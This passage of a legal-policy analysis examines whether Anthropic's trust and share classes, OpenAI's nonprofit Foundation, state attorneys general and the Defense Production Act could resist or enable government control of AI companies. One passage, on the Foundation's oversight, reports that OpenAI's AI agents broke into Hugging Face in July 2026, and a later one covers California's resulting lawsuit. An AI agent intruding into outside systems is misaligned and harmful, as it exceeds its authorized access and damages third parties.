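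The same reasoning applies to a profitable government deal. If the Pentagon offered an AI company a very large contract for work that the directors considered dangerous, a PBC's board could turn it down and cite the stated benefit when stockholders complained. An ordinary board could often turn it down too because, as McDonnell and Rozenshtein acknowledge, the business judgment rule already gives safety-minded managers significant leeway to consider social risks. A board can nearly always say that a dangerous project would hurt the company's reputation or drive away its researchers. The PBC form matters most when the offer is so good that those business reasons are no longer believable, such as a high-priced bid for the whole company.

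Investors may take public-benefit status more seriously than its critics do. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicted that it could lead some of them to discount the stock, especially if it became prominent again, as it arguably did during the Pentagon dispute. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

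Directors who accept the Pentagon's offer can say that a safer world depends on democratic governments having the best AI, and section 365 protects that decision as fully as a refusal. Because the duty strengthens the position of whoever is on the board, it is most useful while the government is relying on contract terms that a company can still refuse, and least useful once the government has chosen the directors.

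Employees can also invoke a published mission, and they do not need legal standing to do so. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes in detail the best-known case, OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. After the board fired chief executive Sam Altman, nearly 670 of the company's roughly 700 employees signed a letter accusing the directors of having "undermined our mission and company". They threatened to leave for Microsoft, which they said had assured them of jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Altman was back within two days, with a new board.

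This is good evidence that staff can force a company to change a decision, but weak evidence that a mission protects anything. The employees cited the mission against the board that was supposed to guard it, and most of their power came from the jobs available to them at Microsoft. Staff who objected to a government order would have less power if every other American developer had received the same order. They could still refuse to do the work, and a government that needs their skills would have to take that seriously.

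## OpenAI's nonprofit control

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, but only OpenAI Group is controlled by a charity. A state attorney general can go to court to protect that charity's purpose. This is an unusual way to enforce an AI company's mission, because the enforcer is a state rather than federal official and can sue without owning shares or having been personally injured.

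### What the Foundation holds

The OpenAI Foundation's Class N stock lets it choose the directors of OpenAI Group, but its wealth is mostly ordinary stock, the 26% stake from the October 2025 restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates critical of the restructuring, valued the stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. The Foundation also has a warrant, which OpenAI says will bring it significant additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still choose the board.

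The fullest public statement of these powers is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement between the state and the nonprofit. It gives only the Foundation the power to appoint directors, but its wording on removal is looser and could allow other stockholders some power to remove them. The Foundation's board is also free to give up its Class N stock, in which case the Foundation would lose the right to appoint directors.

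On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than a PBC's ordinary balancing duty. However, Aguilar and Bracy note that the certificate does not define safety and security decisions, so directors could argue that a particular government contract is an ordinary commercial matter.

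The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. According to the memorandum, a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group will give the committee the right to approve the company's safety decisions. OpenAI has not published that contract, so outsiders don't know exactly what needs approval. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend OpenAI Group's board meetings but does not sit on its board.

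In September 2026 Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not also a director of OpenAI Group. OpenAI had promised to have a second such director by late October, but the two directors it appointed in July joined both boards.

A stock-market listing could put pressure on these arrangements. According to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a listing in June 2026 but had not decided on timing. Going public would not by itself affect the Class N stock. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to create new shares that vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B stock. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the safety committee's contract will remain in force after a listing.

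### How the control has worked in practice

When the nonprofit's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023, investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board and no legal way to reverse the decision, but they had other kinds of influence. By then Microsoft had agreed to invest $13 billion in OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud provider under contract, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Once the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the directors risked controlling a company with almost no employees. Of the four directors who had voted to fire Altman, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board after he returned.

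The directors gave way in 2023 even though no court had overruled them and their legal power was intact. They did so because other people controlled the staff and computing power that gave the company its value. A government could put similar pressure on the Foundation by threatening the company's contracts or its access to chips. The pressure might be weaker if the staff sided with the Foundation, which they did not do in 2023.

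Critics think the Foundation's control is nominal even without a crisis. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called it "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because no one had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business. Experts and advocates made a similar point in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, which describes many ways the for-profit could end up in charge.

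Not For Private Gain bases its criticism on the Foundation's first year, when the Foundation had no chief executive and no publicly known staff helping it oversee the company. The safety committee consists of part-time board members. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the security failures that led up to July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the operating company "ensures safety".

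The best reply is Kolter's testimony at the same trial. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no resistance from the company. Weissman's claim, made before this evidence came out, now looks too strong. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) also called the final deal a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan, though still contrary to the charity's mission.

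Still, a delay that the company accepts is a fairly easy test. Nobody has seen the committee block something that OpenAI's management, investors and most important government customer all wanted. If they all did want the same thing, the overlap between the boards would matter a great deal, because nearly the same people would decide whether OpenAI Group should accept the government's terms and then whether the Foundation should object.

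### What OpenAI promised the two states

To restructure, OpenAI needed to avoid opposition from the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates. Both used this leverage to obtain commitments. Under California's memorandum, some decisions need the Foundation's consent and others require notice to the state.

| Decision | Foundation's written consent | Notice to California |
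|---|---|---|
| Sale or other change of control of OpenAI Group | Needed for a sale of the company or its material assets | 21 days before the Foundation consents |
| Change to OpenAI Group's mission | Needed | 21 days before the Foundation consents |
| Cut to the rights of Class N stock | Needed | 21 days before, if the cut is material |
| Issue of more Class N stock | Needed | None listed |
| Change to governance guidelines | Needed | None listed |
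| Move of either headquarters out of California | None listed | 21 days before the Foundation consents |
| Material change to the safety committee's authority | The Foundation decides | In advance, with no set period |

The state also gets regular meetings with senior people at OpenAI. OpenAI Group must publish the OpenAI Charter and, at least once a year, a report on its mission. OpenAI's April principles omit the Charter's stop-and-assist pledge, but the Charter was still online with the pledge in September 2026, so OpenAI has not formally withdrawn it.

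Delaware obtained a very similar list. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists advance notice of significant governance changes. Not For Private Gain's comparison of the two agreements finds that Delaware's has the same 21-day notice period, except for a move of headquarters.

Disputes under California's agreement go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The attorney general has no veto under the agreement, so one who objected to a change of control would have to persuade the Foundation to stop or ask a court to intervene, possibly within three weeks. The terms offer some help with that deadline, because a notice does not count as filed until it includes all the material facts, and the state can hire experts to review the deal at the Foundation's expense.

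### Who can enforce the charity's purpose

Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and the Delaware Department of Justice considers OpenAI's beneficiaries to be "all of humanity". California's attorney general has authority under a charity supervision law that also covers nonprofits incorporated elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in the state. Voters elect both attorneys general, and the president cannot dismiss them.

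But an attorney general can choose not to act. Elon Musk asked California's attorney general to join his case against OpenAI. The Star's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025) reports that the office refused because Musk had not shown that joining would benefit the public. A group led by Musk had recently bid for control of OpenAI, and in a letter quoted by MLex, the office suggested that he wanted the charity's assets "for his own use".

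In November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack. The complaint relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), so the case may never test the state's powers over charities. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

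Musk's lawsuit dealt more directly with who else can enforce a charitable purpose. He had given about $38 million, which he said was on the understanding that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. OpenAI argued that a donor had no standing to enforce such terms, and that Musk had in any case given the money through intermediaries.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in January 2026. Her order explains that only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California until 1964, when the state's supreme court extended the right to people with a special interest in the trust, such as its trustees. In a later case, a court allowed a donor who had funded a professorship at UCLA to sue when the university failed to meet the conditions of the gift. Gonzalez Rogers concluded that Musk had standing as a donor even though he had used intermediaries.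 Whether he had attached conditions to his gifts was a question for trial.

In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the claims. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). At stake were up to $150 billion for the Foundation, the removal of Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the break-up of the for-profit business (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

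The order on standing is useful to future plaintiffs, but it is one trial judge's reading of California law and does not bind other courts. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* notes that donors elsewhere do not always have standing. By the judge's reasoning, a donor who had attached conditions to a gift could sue to stop the Foundation from handing OpenAI to a government, but an ordinary member of the public could not. A Foundation director who had voted against the deal would probably have standing too, because charity directors have a role much like trustees'.

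### Whether a state could block a transfer to Washington

A state attorney general would be in the strongest position to challenge a transfer of control if the Foundation agreed to it, for example by deciding to give its Class N stock to the federal government. The attorney general could sue the Foundation and ask the court to stop the transfer before it happened. Federal sovereign immunity would probably not prevent the case, because the defendant would be the Foundation. The Foundation's directors might reply that a national project was now the safest way to build the technology, and charity law sometimes treats a gift to a government for public purposes as charitable. But OpenAI's stated purpose is to benefit all of humanity, and a court could reasonably doubt that giving control to one country's government would serve that purpose.

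The state's position is much weaker if a valid federal law compels the transfer. State charity law cannot override a federal statute, and the federal government can take property even when it is held for the public. In United States v. Carmack (1946), the Supreme Court let the federal government take land in Cape Girardeau, Missouri, for a post office and customhouse, even though local authorities held it in trust for public use. A state attorney general could still contest whether the statute covered OpenAI and whether the compensation was fair.

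The outcome is harder to predict if the order's legality is doubtful. The Foundation would usually be the best plaintiff, because it would be losing its own rights. A state would have more trouble suing alone, since federal courts generally do not let a state sue the federal government merely to protect residents from federal law. The state could argue that its duty to supervise charitable assets gives it a separate interest, but little precedent supports using that duty to protect control of an AI company.

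A state might not learn of some forms of federal control. A compulsion order or a new Pentagon contract could determine how OpenAI's models are used without changing who controls OpenAI Group, so the 21-day notice rule would not apply. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the safety committee reviewed its existing Pentagon contract. A valid secret federal order could also prevent OpenAI from telling the state what the order required.

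### State officials as a route to control

The powers that let a state protect the Foundation could also let the state influence it. California and Delaware got 20 concessions from OpenAI without going to trial, because OpenAI wanted their approval. In its November lawsuit, California asks for binding orders to change how OpenAI works. If a judge granted broad orders, or OpenAI settled on similar terms, a state office could end up supervising how the company trains and tests its most capable models, which might be good for safety but would still give a government a say in how a company develops AI.

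A state attorney general could go further by asking a court to remove the Foundation's directors. Courts can generally remove a charity's directors for serious breaches of duty, and may appoint someone to run it in the meantime. Whoever runs the Foundation can choose OpenAI Group's board, so a successful case could change control of an $852 billion company without anyone buying shares. The attorney general would first have to prove the breach to a judge. The new directors would owe the same duty to the charity's mission, and the state could not lawfully use the case to take OpenAI for itself.

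An attorney general who favored a federal takeover could help simply by not objecting to it, since it is very hard to force a prosecutor's office to bring a case. Having two states involved provides some protection, because Delaware could sue even if California chose not to, but both could decide that opposing the federal government was not worth it.

### What the Foundation would keep

If the federal government took the Foundation's shares, it would owe the Foundation compensation. That money would remain charitable, so the directors could not keep it or give it to OpenAI's other investors.

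Instead of taking all the shares, the government could take only the Class N stock and leave the Foundation with its 26% stake. This would let the government appoint the board, and the price might be fairly low. Class N stock does not trade, so the government could argue that it has little market value, while the Foundation would point to the value of the company it controls. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) mentions the $97.4 billion that Musk's group offered for the nonprofit's assets in 2025. That offer is only a rough guide because it covered much more than voting power. If the government bought or was given ordinary stock, such as the 5% stake OpenAI has proposed that AI companies give it, the Foundation would keep its Class N stock.

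The safety committee's contract might outlast the loss of the Class N stock, because it is a separate agreement between the Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a government-appointed board ignored the contract, the Foundation would have a claim for breach. The company might be able to end the contract, depending on terms that OpenAI has not published. A federal law could also override the contract or take it along with the stock.

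When a charity's original purpose becomes impossible or impractical, a court can use the doctrine of cy pres to redirect its property to a purpose close to the original one. The Foundation might not need this, because it can work to make sure advanced AI benefits humanity without running an AI company. It already makes grants for medical research and for helping society prepare for AI, and in March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. With compensation added to its existing wealth, it could pay for a great deal of safety research. A cy pres order could change how the Foundation uses that money but could not restore its power to choose OpenAI's directors.

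## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Unlike the wealthy OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds a single share that pays nothing. The share carries the right to elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. Most of what the trustees could do in a state takeover depends on how secure that right is.

### The 2023 design

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain the trust's design, which they helped draft as the company's outside lawyers. Anthropic's founders expected AI to become immensely powerful and thought the laws and norms that restrain other powerful technologies did not yet restrain AI companies. They also believed Anthropic could lead on safety only if it led commercially, so the structure had to allow investors to profit.

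The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law, which means it exists to achieve a goal and has no particular beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Its goal mirrors Anthropic's, which is to combine profit with developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust agreement instead lets Anthropic enforce the trust, along with any group of stockholders who have held enough of the company for long enough. A government that controlled Anthropic would therefore also control one of the few parties entitled to sue the trustees for neglecting the trust's purpose.

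Anthropic chose the first trustees, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. The trust has five voting seats with one-year terms. A separate administrative trustee, an institution in Delaware, has narrow duties that keep the trust under that state's law. The 2023 design required the trustees to consult the company's directors and chief executive before appointing a new trustee. Under the current rule in the final prospectus, as described in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trustees decide by majority vote after notifying a committee of the board. They can renew their terms without limit.

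At first the trust could elect one of the board's five directors, and the plan was for this to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. By February 2026 the board had seven seats, and the trust could elect four of them.

A contract with Anthropic also lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in order to protect confidential customer information, or if a request would clearly cost far more than it was worth to the trust. This contract matters because the trust's share earns no money, so the trustees may depend on the company to pay for their lawyers.

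### The share classes after the listing

The listing kept the trust's four seats and added a new class of stock for the founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes:

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of general votes, shared among all holders | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
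| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic sold 1.127 billion Class A shares in the offering. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, bought Class N shares in a private sale alongside it. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, all in Class N shares. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic but have no say in choosing its directors. However, Lichtenberg notes that Class N shares turn into Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. A government that bought Amazon's stake would therefore get votes that Amazon does not have, although those votes would count only within the 49.9%.

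Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) reports that the company justifies the founders' special share by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The share also has a practical purpose, since each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock and would otherwise lose votes as they gave it away.

A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot agree, its votes are cast in the same proportions as those of the Class A shares. The Class F share disappears if the number of founders at the company stays below three for 90 days. The Class T share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

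The trust's board majority depends on a further approval for one of its four seats. If that approval were refused, the trustees could fill only three of the seven seats on their own.

### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic's lawyers created ways to change the trust's powers, at least one of which does not need the trustees' consent. The list of these methods has changed over time.

| Period | Who has to agree to a change | Trustees' consent needed |
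|---|---|---|
| 2023 design | The trustees and the stockholders | Yes |
| 2023 design, until the trust could elect a board majority | The trustees and the directors | Yes |
| 2023 design | A supermajority of stockholders | No |
| Certificate of September 2026, for converting the Class T share into ordinary stock | The trust and a supermajority of several share classes | Yes |
| After the listing, as Mowshowitz reads the filing | The founders and the employees | No |

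Morley and colleagues call the stockholder supermajority a failsafe against the trustees and write that the required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a database entry that an AI model checked, puts the required majority at 75% of the voting power until November 2025, excluding the trust's own stock and non-voting preferred stock. There was also an alternative route through majorities of the founders' and preferred shares.

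Suppose that stockholders had 1 billion eligible votes in 2024 and the founders held 300 million of them. The founders and investors with another 450 million votes could together have stripped the trust of its right to elect directors, even if every trustee and the holders of the remaining 250 million votes had objected.

Just before the listing, it was harder to tell who could override the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post from October 2026, examined the certificate of incorporation then in force and found nothing that let other stockholders do so. It concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

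The prospectus cover is consistent with Mowshowitz's reading that the founders and employees can overrule the trust, but does not confirm it. It says the trust "generally" has authority over its four seats, which implies exceptions. It also says employees' shares vote "only on certain limited matters", but does not list them. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) repeated a report that employees would get tie-breaking votes on some issues. Mowshowitz is probably right, but neither the cover nor his summary gives the percentage required to overrule the trust.

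Delaware law normally gives a class of shares its own vote on any amendment that would weaken its special rights, so the trust could block an ordinary amendment aimed at the Class T share. The board, most of which the trust elects, would also have to propose the amendment. To avoid both obstacles, Anthropic would probably have to write an override into the terms of the share or the trust agreement in advance.

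Suppose an override needs a majority of the general vote and a separate majority of the employees' Class E votes, and a proposal would cut the trust's board seats from four to three. If four of the seven founders support it, the Class F share's entire 50.1% of the general vote counts in favor. The proposal then wins the general vote by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every Class A holder, including the other three founders, votes against it. If 51% of the Class E votes are also in favor, the proposal passes and the trust loses its board majority.

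The result changes if the founders are deadlocked, because their share then splits in the same proportion as the Class A vote. If Class A holders vote 60% to 40% against, the proposal fails. If the override instead required 75% of the general vote, the founders would need another 24.9 percentage points, about half of all Class A votes.

On these assumptions, the employees have a veto they could use to protect the trust, but it might not last through a government takeover of management. If employees lose their Class E shares when they leave, whoever runs the company can change who can vote by firing some people and hiring others.

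### Notice without a veto

The 2023 design gave the trustees a right to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company. According to loops, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. Both are among the most important events in a state takeover, so it matters whether the trust still has this right.

It is unclear whether the notice right remained in effect after the listing. The cover of the prospectus describes the trust's power to elect and remove directors but does not mention notice. This omission is weak evidence that the right is gone, because a one-page summary of voting rights could easily leave out a right that involves no vote. The right could also continue in a separate agreement between the trust and the company.

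Advance notice gives the trustees time to respond to a decision, though it does not by itself let them stop it. Suppose Anthropic's management plans to give the Pentagon a model's weights, the files that contain what the model has learned. With two weeks' warning, the trustees could ask for the risk assessment, raise their objections with the directors they elected, and replace any who intended to approve the transfer. If the trustees learned of the deal only after the transfer, replacing the directors would not recover the weights.

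A government could avoid the notice rule without breaking it. It might get what it wanted by using a model that stayed on Anthropic's own servers, and that use probably would not count as a transfer. It could also order the company to remove a safeguard, which the rule would not cover because a safeguard is not a model. A valid secrecy order could keep the company from telling the trustees anything.

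The OpenAI Foundation has a stronger position here than the LTBT, because a sale of OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's consent. The LTBT has only a right to be notified, and that right may no longer exist.

### The "powerless trust" criticism

AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, argued that the trust might be powerless. Stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it, and Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check how easily. On this view, Anthropic wanted credit for a restraint without having shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked.

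AI Lab Watch later obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports only one moderately important new fact, the size of the majorities needed to change the trust. AI Lab Watch found nothing alarming and counted that slightly in Anthropic's favor, but thought all the original concerns still stood in some form.

Anthropic's lawyers had already argued that the failsafe was needed because nobody outside the trust can vote the trustees out, so investors needed some protection if the trustees used their power badly. Morley and colleagues also describe the trust as a modest experiment that might need changing. A paper that Fortune reported on in June 2026 called Anthropic's structure a better model than OpenAI's and identified investors' ability to terminate the arrangement as the key difference.

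That defense is reasonable if the main danger is a trust that behaves badly, but it does not address AI Lab Watch's complaint that even a well-behaved trust might be unable to resist stockholders.

The listing has changed who those stockholders are. Outside investors can no longer win a general vote against the founders, and if Mowshowitz is right, overruling the trust requires both the founders and employees. Most of the people with that power work at Anthropic, and many presumably joined because they believe in its mission. This should make the trust safer from investors who want higher profits. The trust is weaker in a dispute with the founders, which was always more likely because they run the company.

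The change probably protects the trust a little better from a government. Amazon and Google are large government contractors, and officials could also threaten their other business. If the two companies had kept decisive votes over the trust, Washington could have pressured them quietly. Now it would have to win over at least four founders and a majority of the voting employees, who would be much harder to pressure in secret. A government could also try to seize the control shares, which would make persuasion unnecessary.

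The complaint about secrecy was still partly justified in October 2026. As loops pointed out, the certificate then in force refers to a Voting Agreement that the trust seems to have joined. Anthropic had not published the agreement, which could limit whom the trustees may appoint. The trust's right to elect four directors would give it much less power if the agreement determined who they had to be.

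Mowshowitz worries instead that the LTBT looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Such trustees might be very good at choosing competent directors but still give way when a general tells them that national security requires the model.

### What the trust has done

The trust's most visible work has been appointing directors to Anthropic's board. By October 2026 three of its appointees were serving: Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former deputy chief of staff in the Trump White House. Anthropic did not say that the trust had chosen Liddell, but loops infers it because the other seats were accounted for.

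The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps, a software executive, resigned in May. The vacancy left three directors elected by the trust and three who were not. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For about five months the trust had a legal right to elect a board majority and did not use it. The trustees may have had good reasons, such as a difficult search, but if a government had taken control in September, the directors they had elected would not have been a majority.

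The trustees have also been choosing one another. Lichtenberg lists four in office in late October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank and once advised Senator John McCain
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on national security

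Three of the four trustees have worked for the government or advised people in it. They would probably understand a government demand better than most trustees, and officials might take their objections more seriously. But they might also be more willing to believe that the government should get what it asks for. The trust's purpose would allow them to conclude in good faith that state control of advanced AI was best for humanity.

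According to Anthropic, the trust advises the board and the company's leaders in addition to selecting directors. It reportedly had a part in the decision to give only a limited group of users access to Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models. None of the trust's published powers lets it approve or block a release, so its influence must have come through advice or the directors it had elected. If the report is right, it shows that management listens to the trustees on an important safety question, but it is much weaker evidence that the trustees could stop a release that management wanted.

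### What the trustees could do on the day of a takeover

If the government announced that it would decide how Anthropic's models are used, and the trustees thought this was dangerous, they could replace directors, sue, speak publicly or resign.

Replacing directors is the most powerful of these. The trust is the only holder of Class T stock, so it needs no other votes and could probably act fast. Four new directors who agreed with the trustees could refuse contract terms, send the company's lawyers to court, or dismiss a chief executive who wanted to cooperate.

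Several people could obstruct the trustees. Whoever holds the extra approval over the fourth seat could withhold it, leaving the trustees one vote short of a majority. The founders and employees could use the override, if it works as Mowshowitz thinks, although organizing a vote would take time. The staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Even if the trustees did replace directors, the new ones would have to obey any valid compulsion order that bound the old ones. The trust's power over the board therefore matters most while Anthropic still has a lawful choice.

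The trustees' best lawsuit would defend their own share. If Anthropic's management ignored the trust's choice of directors, the trust could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to decide who the rightful directors were. The court decides such disputes routinely and often quickly. The trustees could also sue over the information contract, or over the notice right if it survives. They probably could not sue on their own over the directors' balancing duty.

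The trust would find it harder to sue the government, because it would probably have standing only if officials tried to take the Class T share or cancel its votes. Anthropic would have to bring any challenge to an order about a model.

The trustees' opponents could also try to cut off funding for a lawsuit. The trustees would need the company to fund it, and managers who had accepted the government's terms might call the expense unreasonable. The trustees could contest that, or find a donor or pro bono lawyers, but they would lose time. A government-controlled Anthropic could also use its right to enforce the trust to sue the trustees in return, arguing that their resistance was harming the mission.

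Speaking publicly is easier and doesn't require legal standing. The trustees already have one formal outlet, since Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust. But that report is annual, so in an emergency the trustees would do better to go to the press. A warning from a former Federal Reserve chairman and a government science adviser would get attention in Congress and among Anthropic's staff. The staff may have the votes to protect the trust, and they could refuse to do the work.

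The president cannot dismiss a trustee for criticizing him, but confidentiality agreements could limit what the trustees reveal, and disclosing classified information could be a crime. Officials could also keep the trustees out of classified discussions so that they had nothing specific to disclose. The trustees could still tell the public that the company had stopped answering their questions.

Nobody could realistically stop the trustees from resigning, but resigning would probably help the government. The directors already in office would stay, and the remaining trustees would choose replacements for the trustees who resigned by majority vote. With four trustees, an appointment needs three votes. If the two most opposed to the government resigned, the other two could fill the empty seats with its supporters. If all four resigned, a court might have to appoint new trustees, and the Class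 T share would go unused in the meantime. A trustee who objects to a takeover does more good by staying, unless resigning is likely to persuade the founders or the staff to act.

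## Government orders that leave the board in place

To compel an AI company, the federal government would most likely use the Defense Production Act (DPA), which can force a company to supply something, or export-control law, which can force it to stop supplying it. Officials threatened Anthropic with the DPA in February 2026 and used export-control law against it in June.

### How a DPA order works

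Title I of the DPA gives the president two different powers over a supplier. The first lets the government require a company to fill its order before anyone else's, which Rozenshtein (2026) calls queue-jumping in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. Agencies do this routinely, including for software. If Anthropic were short of computing power, a priority order could put the Pentagon's requests ahead of a bank's, but the Pentagon would get the same model as the bank.

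The other power, allocation, goes much further. The president can require any capable company to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since then. Courts have therefore had little chance to decide how far it reaches.

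A priority order is usually a rated order, a purchase order with a government rating. A DX rating outranks a DO rating, and both outrank unrated work. Under Commerce Department regulations, a company has ten working days to accept or reject a DX order and fifteen for a DO order, and it normally has to accept. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, the company may reject an order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regularly established terms of sale.

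Willfully disobeying an order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company worth more than a trillion dollars, but prosecutors could also charge individual executives. The government can also ask a court to enforce the order. A company that defied the court would be in contempt, and judges can impose much larger fines for that.

The conditions in Title I may not help an AI company much. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes two findings the president must make, that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. The report presents these findings as a condition on any use of Title I, but the statute's wording attaches them to controlling a material's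 general distribution in the market. An order for one agency's supply of a model probably would not need them, though they might be needed for an order that took most of Anthropic's computing power away from its commercial customers.

### Immunity for obeying

Under section 707 of the DPA, nobody is liable for damages or penalties for an act that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If a priority order made Anthropic cut off the bank, the bank could not recover damages for the interruption. The section would probably also protect directors from damages if a stockholder sued them over the balancing duty, and it might prevent California from penalizing a company for departing from its published safety framework.

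Informal government pressure may also excuse a company for delivering late to other customers. In 1976 a federal appeals court threw out a verdict against the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas for delivering airliners late. It reasoned that officials' informal requests to put military work first could excuse the delay, as formal orders could.

However, immunity does not entitle a company to reimbursement for the costs of obeying an order. Two chemical companies that had made Agent Orange, the herbicide used in the Vietnam War, contributed to a $180 million settlement with veterans and then asked the government to reimburse them. In Hercules v. United States (1996), the Supreme Court refused, because section 707 gives companies a defense against claims but no right to reimbursement.

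Section 707 protects a company only for complying with an order, so the order's exact scope matters to a board. If the order covers one agency and the company gives three agencies access, the section does not protect its choice to include the other two. The protection also covers only damages and penalties, so a court can still stop a transfer that no order required. Directors should therefore insist on a written order that specifies the model, the agency and the use.

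The penalties and the immunity together give a board strong reason to obey. Directors could face prosecution for refusing a valid order, but they probably won't be liable for complying with an invalid one. A cautious board may therefore comply even if its lawyers think the order is probably unlawful.

### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the Defense Production Act (DPA) expires unless Congress renews it. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950 and let it lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, the second time in October and November 2025.

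In early December 2026 the Act was in force, but only until December 11. The latest renewal was a single clause in a stopgap funding law that moved the expiry date from September 30 (Congressional Record, 2026). According to *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026), the Senate passed that law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and it took effect when it was signed on September 2.

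A lapse would give companies only partial relief. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies cannot issue new rated contracts during a lapse, but can arguably place new rated orders under some contracts they have already awarded. An AI company that had signed a rated contract could still receive orders under it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the immunity in section 707 among the few provisions that do not expire.

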